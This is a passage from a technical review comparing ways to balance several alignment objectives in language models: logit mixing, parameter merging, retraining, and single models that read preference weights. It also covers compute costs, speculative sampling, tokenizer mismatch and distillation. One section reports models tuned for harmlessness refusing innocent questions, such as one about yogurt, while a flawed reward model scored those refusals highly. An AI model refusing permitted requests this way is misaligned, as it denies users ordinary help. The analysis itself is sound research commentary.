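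Attention layers allow the same kind of cancellation. They multiply two matrices to determine which earlier tokens matter, so reversing the signs of both leaves the output unchanged. Averaging the original layer with the reversed one would set both matrices to zero. Two short tuning runs from one reference model are unlikely to end up so far apart, which may be why merging works as well as it does.

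Merging and mixing coincide if tuning changes only a linear last layer. In that case, every model computes the same internal vector h from the text, and model i multiplies it by its own matrix Wᵢ to get the logits. The weighted sum of the logits is

w₁W₁h + … + w_M W_M h = (w₁W₁ + … + w_M W_M)h

The right-hand side is the merged model, so a developer could run one network and get the mixture's output exactly.

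This is approximately true whenever tuning changes the parameters only slightly. The logits then change roughly in proportion to the parameters, so averaging the parameters gives nearly the same result as averaging the logits. The two methods should therefore differ more after longer or stronger tuning, and at weights far outside the range from 0 to 1. The merged model's collapse at weights of 5 and −4 fits this pattern.

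### Direct tests since 2024

Later studies mostly use MOD as a baseline for other methods. The studies of reward-model guidance all reported a larger hypervolume for their own methods than for MOD. The most useful later comparison of mixing and merging comes from the 2025 work on learned weights. The mixture beat the merged model on the worst-served objective, but only the mixture had learned weights.

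*Evolutionary Soups* (2026) compares MOD with merging and retraining on three tasks. When one objective has all the weight, mixing and merging both reduce to the model tuned for that objective, so they should score the same. Their scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, differ by 0.0004, 0.004 and 0.002 on the three tasks. Gaps of a few thousandths elsewhere in the results are therefore probably noise, especially since the MOD figures come from single runs.

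Retraining should match mixing and merging at this setting too, since the weighted reward is then a single reward. It does on two of the tasks, but on the third, Beaver, it scores 0.651 while mixing and merging both score 0.960. The retraining run must have differed in something besides its objective, or gone badly. Beating retraining may therefore show only that the baseline was weak. This result also suggests that retraining can fall well short of an oracle, though *Merge and Guide*, which also uses MOD as a baseline, calls it one.

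### Combining the models during training

MOD combines models only after each has finished training alone. Two recent methods combine them along the way, which keeps them from drifting apart.

*Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (Ghari, Sciabola and Wang, 2025) describes a method that includes merging and retraining as special cases. It trains a separate copy of the model for each objective. After every m training steps, it averages the copies' parameters and restarts all the copies from that average. The method is ordinary merging if m equals the whole length of training. If m is 1, it becomes retraining on the weighted sum of the rewards, because averaging the copies after one step has the same effect as taking one step on that sum.

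They tested intermediate values of m on three tasks, each with three equally weighted objectives. One task was summarising Reddit posts with Llama 3.2 3B, and the other two were designing molecules and DNA sequences with GPT-2 models. The table gives average scores, which are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Retraining | Merging once | Merging repeatedly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 1.291 | 1.306 | 1.402 |
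| DNA sequences | 0.567 | 0.567 | 0.593 |
| Reddit summaries | 0.453 | 0.473 | 0.485 |

Repeated merging performed best each time. On summaries, even a single merge beat retraining, as mixing had in the earlier Reddit test. But for that task, Ghari and colleagues tried seven sets of merging weights and kept the one with the highest reward-model scores, which favours both merging methods. Their retraining baseline also differs from the plain weighted sum in their theory. They did not test mixing, and their method requires the user's weights before training starts, so it loses the main advantage of combining models afterwards.

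Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, combine outputs instead, and the user can still change the weights later. Their method, PRISM, trains one "positive" model for each reward and one "negative" model that learns to fail on any of them. All of these are the same network with different learned prefixes, which are vectors added to the prompt. At every token, the software computes

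α₁ × logits₁ + … + α_N × logits_N − γ × negative logits

where the αs minus γ add up to one. The mixture itself writes the responses used in training, and each round of training treats the current mixture as the reference model. The theorem behind the weighted product therefore applies to each small step, not to the distance from the original model.

Liang and colleagues compared PRISM with three ways of training one model on combined rewards. The models answered science questions and received separate rewards for answering correctly and for using the required format. The overall score averages format, accuracy and the share of answers that meet both requirements, across two benchmarks, of which GPQA is the harder.

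| Model | Overall: best retrained | Overall: PRISM | GPQA accuracy: best retrained | GPQA accuracy: PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 45.0 | 62.7 | 30.8 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 63.3 | 65.9 | 29.0 | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 68.7 | 69.3 | 29.9 | 31.9 |

The published overall score for PRISM on Qwen2.5 1.5B is 71.3, a lead of 8 points, but it seems to contain an arithmetic error. The three GPQA scores average 47.6, not the 58.45 in the paper, and correcting this reduces the lead to 2.6 points. The large gain on DeepSeek-R1 1.5B comes mostly from following the required format. On GPQA, PRISM did so 81 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the best retrained model, but its accuracy was only about two points higher.

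PRISM had the highest average score on all three test sets when balancing helpfulness against safety with Qwen2.5 3B. It led by 0.04 to 0.15 points, where average scores were roughly 3 to 6.

One of the tool-use experiments comes closest to a test of MOD. Liang and colleagues trained each positive and negative model on its own responses instead of the mixture's, and combined the models only afterwards. This version scored 34.6 on one of the benchmark's two measures of accuracy, compared with 36.2 for full PRISM and 36.4 for the best retrained model. On the other measure, the scores were 52.5, 53.5 and 52.1. Combining the outputs of separately trained models did about as well as retraining, and training on the mixture's own responses added between one and two points. However, the models shared one network, so the result may not hold for fully separate models.

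### One model that reads the weights

*Which Preferences to Train On?* trains a single Llama 2 7B model to follow prefixes such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". During training, an adversary shifts the choice of preference weights towards those on which the model currently performs worst. The table below compares this method, MAESTRO, with rewarded soups and three other methods. Bone Soups merges models each trained on a blend of objectives, Rewards-in-Context (RiC) writes target scores into the prompt, and Panacea builds the preference weights into the network's adapters. Each cell gives the hypervolume, then the mean inner product, averaged over five runs.

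| Method | Harmless and helpful | Humorous and helpful | Good and faithful summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 8.79 / 0.98 | 5.54 / 1.00 | 0.92 / 0.33 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 / 1.12 | 6.98 / 1.23 | 1.47 / 0.65 |
| RiC | 6.60 / 0.83 | 4.55 / 0.90 | 1.32 / 0.33 |
| Panacea | 7.72 / 0.77 | 4.46 / 0.77 | 0.79 / 0.67 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 / 1.32 | 8.87 / 1.51 | 1.48 / 0.60 |

MAESTRO's hypervolume was 20 per cent larger than rewarded soups' on the first pair and 60 per cent larger on the second. MAESTRO also matched or exceeded retraining for each set of weights. It took about 9 GPU hours to train, compared with 19 for the two models behind rewarded soups and 102 for eleven retrained models. MOD would need the same two single-objective models as rewarded soups, so it no longer has a clear advantage in training compute over the best single-model method.

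The study describes MOD without testing it. Mixing outperformed rewarded soups in 2024, but on different data and measures, so we can't tell from that result whether a mixture would close the gap. However, when the researchers changed only the prefix, a single model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness traced most of the curve for humour and helpfulness. A mixture can't do this, because it needs a model already tuned for each objective.

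*One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also puts the weights in the prompt, but its method, MOC, uses them partly as targets for the rewards. Training rewards a high weighted score and penalises the distance between the weights and the rescaled rewards. With a 70/30 weighting, the model is therefore trained partly to score near 0.7 and 0.3, not just to maximise the weighted total. A model could do well by MOD's standard and poorly by MOC's, or the reverse.

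With Llama 2 7B, MOC had a hypervolume of 10.2 for harmlessness and helpfulness, compared with 9.3 for RiC, 9.0 for retraining and 8.9 for rewarded soups. For humour and helpfulness it reached 14.2, and no other method exceeded 6.8. The comparison favours MOC because He and colleagues evaluated it at eleven settings of the weights but retraining at only five, and extra points can increase a hypervolume but never reduce it. They evaluated MODPO, a DPO-based form of retraining, at just one setting, so its score of 3.7 is weak evidence of what it could achieve.

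Rewarded soups already followed the weights well in these tests. He et al. ranked each method's outputs by their balance of rewards and compared that order with the order of the weights. The rank correlation for rewarded soups was 1.00 on humour and helpfulness and 0.96 on harmlessness and helpfulness, while MOC scored 1.00 on both pairs. They say that controlling a model during decoding adds delay and may damage the text, but they didn't test MOD.

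The two studies rank the older methods differently. RiC beat rewarded soups on hypervolume in both of He and colleagues' main tests, but lost to it on both dialogue pairs in *Which Preferences to Train On?*. The datasets may partly explain this, since the MAESTRO figures come from BeaverTails and the MOC figures from Anthropic's dialogue data. Reproducing a rival method is also difficult. When the MAESTRO researchers reimplemented MO-ODPO, another single-model method, they got almost no trade-off curve, although its developers had reported a wide one. The MAESTRO team attributes this to its own setup rather than the method.

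### What the reward models measure

Nearly all these curves depend on learned reward models, often the ones used in training. *Which Preferences to Train On?* rescored the existing responses with different reward models. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but RiC's curve collapsed, which means much of RiC's earlier score had come from fitting particular reward models.

The same check exposed a flaw in the original harmlessness reward model. On Anthropic's dialogue data, models with a high weight on harmlessness refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The original reward model gave these refusals high scores, whereas the new one gave them low scores. He and colleagues used a GPT-2 reward model of the same kind as the original. Under such a reward model, a method can appear to offer an excellent range of trade-offs by refusing more questions as the harmlessness weight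 rises.

The choice of objectives matters as well. The researchers had two reward models rank pairs of responses from the untuned reference model and counted how often they agreed:

| Pair of objectives | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Harmless and helpful, both dialogue datasets | 26% |
| Humorous and helpful, BeaverTails | 36% |
| Humorous and helpful, Anthropic's data | 38% |
| Good and faithful summaries, Reddit | 44% |

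Two unrelated rewards would agree half the time. By that standard, harmlessness and helpfulness conflict strongly, while the two summary rewards are nearly unrelated. With another pair of summary rewards, MAESTRO gave almost the same responses at every setting, and even separately retrained models differed only slightly. Mixing therefore beat retraining most clearly on Reddit summaries, a task with little conflict between the rewards. That fits the theory of token-level mixing, in which errors are larger when the models will disagree later in a response. The results for harmlessness and helpfulness are less clear. Mixing did slightly worse than retraining in the tests with DPO-style training, but Shi and colleagues report no such shortfall in the PPO tests.

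The models are also small or old by current standards. Shi and colleagues' PPO tests and both single-model studies mainly use Llama 2 7B, which Meta released in 2023, while Liang and colleagues and Ghari and colleagues used models with at most 3 billion parameters. A fair update would tune a larger recent model separately for two conflicting objectives, then compare mixing, merging, retraining and a weight-reading model at equal KL divergence from the reference. It would score them all with reward models that were not used to train any of them.

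## What does mixing cost, and what must the models share?

Mixing M models takes about M times as much computation per token as running one of them, and several times the memory. Adapters reduce the memory, and speculative sampling reduces the number of passes. A developer who has settled on one balance of objectives can train a single model to imitate the mixture. In every case, the models must divide text into the same tokens, or the software must translate between their different tokens. The software must also be able to read each model's probabilities.

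### The cost of each token

Each of the M models has to process the latest token before the software can combine their logits, so each new token takes M forward passes, or runs of a network. The computer also has to hold M sets of parameters and M caches of intermediate results for earlier tokens.

Llama 2 7B's parameters take up about 13.5 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and its cache for a 4,000-token conversation adds about 2 gigabytes. Three tuned copies, each with its own cache, need about 47 gigabytes. Running them on separate processors saves time but doesn't reduce the total computation.

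| Set-up for three objectives | Full sets of parameters | Caches | Passes per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three tuned copies | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| One model with three low-rank adapters | 1, plus the adapters | 3 | 3 |
| One model with three prompts | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| A merged or distilled model | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Low-rank adapters avoid most of the extra memory for parameters, because all the objectives share one base model. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) lists 7,264 million trainable parameters for full tuning of Qwen2.5-7B and 19 million for a small adapter, so three such adapters add less than 1 per cent to the parameter count. But each adapter changes the network's activations from the first layers onwards, so each objective still needs its own forward pass and key-value cache.

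Adapters may also produce somewhat lower quality than full tuning. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the fully tuned model had a win rate of 45.5 per cent, compared with 41.5 for the small adapter and 42.5 for one 16 times larger. At the learning rate that suited full tuning, no adapter had a win rate above 13.5 per cent.

Zhu and colleagues also replaced the second model with one extra trainable layer at the bottom of the network. They ran the text through the network once with this layer and once without it, then blended the two sets of logits. Blending the two paths in early layers would save most of a pass, but it often produced repeated exclamation marks. The extra layer saves memory, but even with blending at the end, it scored only 50.3 on Arena-Hard with Qwen2.5-7B at twice the trained alignment strength, while a mixture of two full models scored 58.0.

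### Drafting with part of the formula

Speculative sampling reduces the number of passes without changing the token-level distribution. It relies on the fact that a network can score many known tokens in one pass, although it has to generate new ones one at a time. Developers normally use it to speed up one large model with a small one. Dekoninck and colleagues extended it to formulas over several models. With two models, it works as follows:

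1. One model drafts several tokens. The software keeps its probability q for every possible token at each position.
2. The other model scores the whole draft in a single pass.
3. The software computes the mixture's probability r at each position and accepts each drafted token with probability min(1, r/q).
4. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement in proportion to max(0, r − q).
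5. The drafting model continues from there.

*Lossless but Not Free* (2026) gives a short proof that this kind of procedure is exact. The chance of drafting and accepting a given token is q × min(1, r/q), which equals min(q, r). Replacements add max(0, r − q), which brings the total to r.

In the lock-opening example, the helpful model drafts "Sure" 70.5 per cent of the time, but the 70/30 mixture should produce it 45.3 per cent of the time. The software therefore accepts "Sure" in 64 per cent of cases. It always accepts "Well" and "Sorry", which the helpful model drafts less often than the mixture should produce them. After a rejection, the software picks "Well" 60 per cent of the time and "Sorry" 40 per cent, so the final output matches the mixture's probabilities exactly.

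With more than two models, the software adds one term of the formula at a time and repeats the check, until the tokens follow the full formula. Each term has its own draft length, the number of tokens that accumulate before the software evaluates that term.

### Why stronger steering is slower

The saving depends on how often the software accepts a drafted token. The probability of acceptance is 1 − ½ Σ|q − r|, summed over the vocabulary, so it falls as the mixture moves away from the drafting model. If every token has the same acceptance rate a and both models take equally long per call, a draft of s tokens takes s + 1 calls and yields 1 + a + … + a^(s−1) tokens on average. Ordinary mixing takes two calls per token. The next table applies this to the lock-opening models, with the helpful model drafting.

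| Weight on the helpful model | Drafts accepted | Best draft length | Calls per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 92% | 5 | 1.40 |
| 0.7 | 75% | 2 | 1.72 |
| 0.5 | 57% | 2 | 1.91 |

Speculation therefore helps least when two conflicting objectives have similar weights, which is also when a user has most reason to mix them.

Dekoninck and colleagues got much better results in 2023. Two formulas that each combined four models needed 1.32 and 1.44 calls per token, compared with 4 for ordinary mixing, and the time per token fell from 97.0 milliseconds to 43.3 and 46.1. Time fell less than the number of calls, probably because checking several tokens takes longer than generating one. Giving a prompted copy more weight relative to the plain model raised the number of calls per token, as the acceptance formula predicts.

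The conditions were favourable. All four models were Llama 2 13B Chat with different prompts, so their predictions probably agreed more than those of models tuned for conflicting rewards. The software also drafted tokens using a simple table of likely next tokens, built from the same dataset as the test questions. Formulas that include a classifier gain less, because the classifier has to run at every token.

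### Taking turns

Ordinary speculative sampling can be slower than plain mixing if the software rejects too many drafts. *Speculative Ensemble* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reduces this risk by having the models take turns. When a model checks a draft, the same pass also gives its prediction for the token after the draft. The software cannot accept a token drawn from that prediction right away, because the prediction comes from one model rather than the mixture. Instead, it uses the token to start the next draft, which the other model checks. With drafts of one token each, two models never need more calls than plain mixing, even if the software rejects every draft.

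The table shows speeds relative to ordinary mixing, across tests of coding, mathematics, general knowledge and summarising.

| Combination | Fixed drafting model | Taking turns |
|---|---|---|
| Average of two models | 1.06–1.27 | 1.34–1.62 |
| Average of three models | 0.92–0.98 | 1.27–1.85 |
| Subtracting a small model's logits | 0.93–2.04 | 1.11–2.23 |

Fu and colleagues also prove that the acceptance rate for an average is never below the drafting model's weight, because the average always includes that share of the drafting model's probability. A product has no such minimum. Suppose one model gives three tokens probabilities of about 0.99, 0.01 and 0.000001, and the other gives the same values in reverse order. An equally weighted product puts 83 per cent on the middle token, and the software accepts only 9 per cent of drafts, compared with about half for the average. The paper tests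 only averages and subtraction, so the speeds it reports are only a rough guide for a weighted product with positive weights.

### Models with different vocabularies

Adding models' logits makes sense only if the same position in each list stands for the same token. Models tuned from the same reference model normally meet this condition, but models from different families usually don't, because their tokenizers differ. For example, one tokenizer may treat "Sofia" as a single token while another splits it into "So" and "fia".

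Several methods translate between vocabularies. For example, GaC maps every model onto the union of all the vocabularies, and UniTE aligns only each model's most probable tokens. Such translation works for short answers but can fail over long ones. If the mixture picks "So", a model whose vocabulary has "Sofia" as one token must continue from a fragment that was rare in its training data. Its next prediction may be nonsense, and later predictions build on the error.

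*When to Ensemble* measured the loss in performance from averaging the probabilities of Qwen2.5-7B and InternLM3-8B. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems that the models solved step by step, they scored 72.4 and 74.8 alone but 59.6 when UniTE combined their predictions at every token. The paper's own method, SAFE, raised the combined score to 77.6. In SAFE, one model drafts a few tokens and the other checks them in one pass. SAFE then combines their predictions only where the preceding text ends at a token boundary in both vocabularies and the models don't already agree.

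SAFE treats the models as agreeing if a token's average probability exceeds one half, since no other token can then have a higher average. This test can fail when the probabilities from three or more models are multiplied instead of averaged. For example, if three models give one token probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.0001, its average is 0.6, but a token with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 has a product more than 100 times as large.

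Chan and colleagues avoid matching tokens by converting every model's predictions to bytes, the units in which computers store text. The probability that the next byte is "S" is the total probability of every continuation that starts with "S", whichever tokens it uses. Since the text so far may end in the middle of a token, their software has to track several ways of dividing it into tokens. It keeps at most 20, so the conversion is approximate.

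Every text has exactly one byte sequence, so bytes always give the models a common set of symbols to predict. However, converting token probabilities into byte probabilities involves summing over tokens, and multiplying the models' probabilities after this sum can give a different result from multiplying them before it. Mixing byte by byte can therefore differ from mixing token by token, even when the models share a vocabulary.

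### Measured run times

Chan and colleagues timed two-prompt mixtures on writing JSON in a given format. The table gives the average seconds per answer. Sequential Monte Carlo, which corrects the token-level mixture towards the exact one, used 10, 25 or 75 partial responses at once.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one prompt | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Token-level mixing | 1.93 | 2.19 |
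| Sequential Monte Carlo, 10 particles | 4.62 | 4.86 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, 25 particles | 8.62 | 9.14 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, 75 particles | 19.54 | 26.24 |

Token-level mixing took six to eight times as long as a single model. Chan and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the second forward pass, but that should only double the time, as it did for Dekoninck and colleagues. Much of the rest is probably overhead, since the models ran on two graphics cards while a third combined their predictions. A better implementation could be considerably faster.

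Using ten particles took only a little over twice as long as token-level mixing, because the software can process them in parallel. Working in bytes was much slower, because each token becomes several bytes and each byte requires its own step. With ten particles, it took 76 to 155 seconds per answer, which makes the method in its present form too slow for live conversation.

### Access to the probabilities

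Mixing requires every model's probability for every token that could be chosen. Developers can read these from open-weight models, but many commercial interfaces return only the text, or the probabilities of a few top tokens. A token missing from such a list could have any probability from zero up to the lowest one listed. An average of the models' probabilities changes little across this range, but a product can change by orders of magnitude.

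A similar problem arises when software removes unlikely tokens to avoid sampling nonsense. A common rule, top-p sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the lock-opening example with p = 0.9, it keeps "Sure" and "Well" from the helpful model, and "Sorry" and "Well" from the harmless model. Mixing after this step gives "Well" every time, because a zero from either model makes the product zero. Applying top-p after mixing keeps all three tokens, with probabilities of 0.453, 0.410 and 0.137.

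Developers should therefore normally remove tokens after mixing. When the mixing involves subtraction, however, they should remove tokens first, as in DExperts. Temperature divides all the logits by one number, so developers can apply it before or after mixing, provided that every model uses the same temperature.

### Training one model to imitate the mixture

A developer who no longer needs to change the mixing weights can distil the mixture by training one model to reproduce its predictions. Zhu and colleagues did this for a mixture of a reference model and one aligned model. At each token of the training text, they blended the two models' logits at a chosen strength λ. They started the new model as a copy of the reference and trained it to reduce KL(new model || mixture).

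Their reference was a 1.5B reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The aligned model was DeepScaleR, which had learned to reason more briefly during a further 3,800 GPU hours of training. The table gives accuracy on two AIME mathematics competitions and MATH-500, then the average reduction in answer length relative to the reference.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | Shorter by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
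| Reference | 30.0 | 19.6 | 80.2 | – |
| Aligned (DeepScaleR) | 37.5 | 30.4 | 85.2 | 34% |
| Distilled, λ = 0.5 | 38.3 | 28.8 | 83.7 | 17% |
| Distilled, λ = 1.5 | 41.3 | 30.8 | 85.2 | 37% |
| Distilled, λ = 2 | 37.5 | 28.3 | 85.0 | 42% |
| Distilled, λ = 10 | 29.6 | 25.0 | 81.6 | 51% |

At λ = 1.5, the distilled model matched or beat the aligned model on every test and wrote slightly shorter answers. Its lead on AIME 2024 is only 9 of 240 sampled answers, so it could be due to chance. Answers get steadily shorter as λ rises, which is stronger evidence that distillation preserves control over the strength of alignment.

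The experiment did not compare the distilled models with live mixtures at the same λ, so it does not show how much performance is lost in distillation. It also did not combine several objectives. A model could be trained with the same loss to imitate a 70/30 mixture of helpful and harmless models, but it would also learn the errors that token-level mixing introduces.

Distillation saves compute overall when many people use the same weights. Zhu and colleagues trained on about 19 million tokens (200 steps of 16 examples, each 4,000 to 8,000 tokens long). If each token takes about three forward passes to update the model and one for each of the two source models, training takes roughly 95 million passes. Live mixing of two models requires one extra pass per token, so distillation would start saving compute after about 95 million generated tokens, or around 7,600 of the reference model's long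 AIME answers. Speculative sampling would raise that threshold.

Live mixing is better while the mixing weights are still changing, or when each user sets their own. A developer could use it to find a few popular combinations of weights and distil only those. Parameter merging also gives a single network, without the training that distillation requires, so it is worth testing first, particularly if the models have stayed close to their shared reference model.
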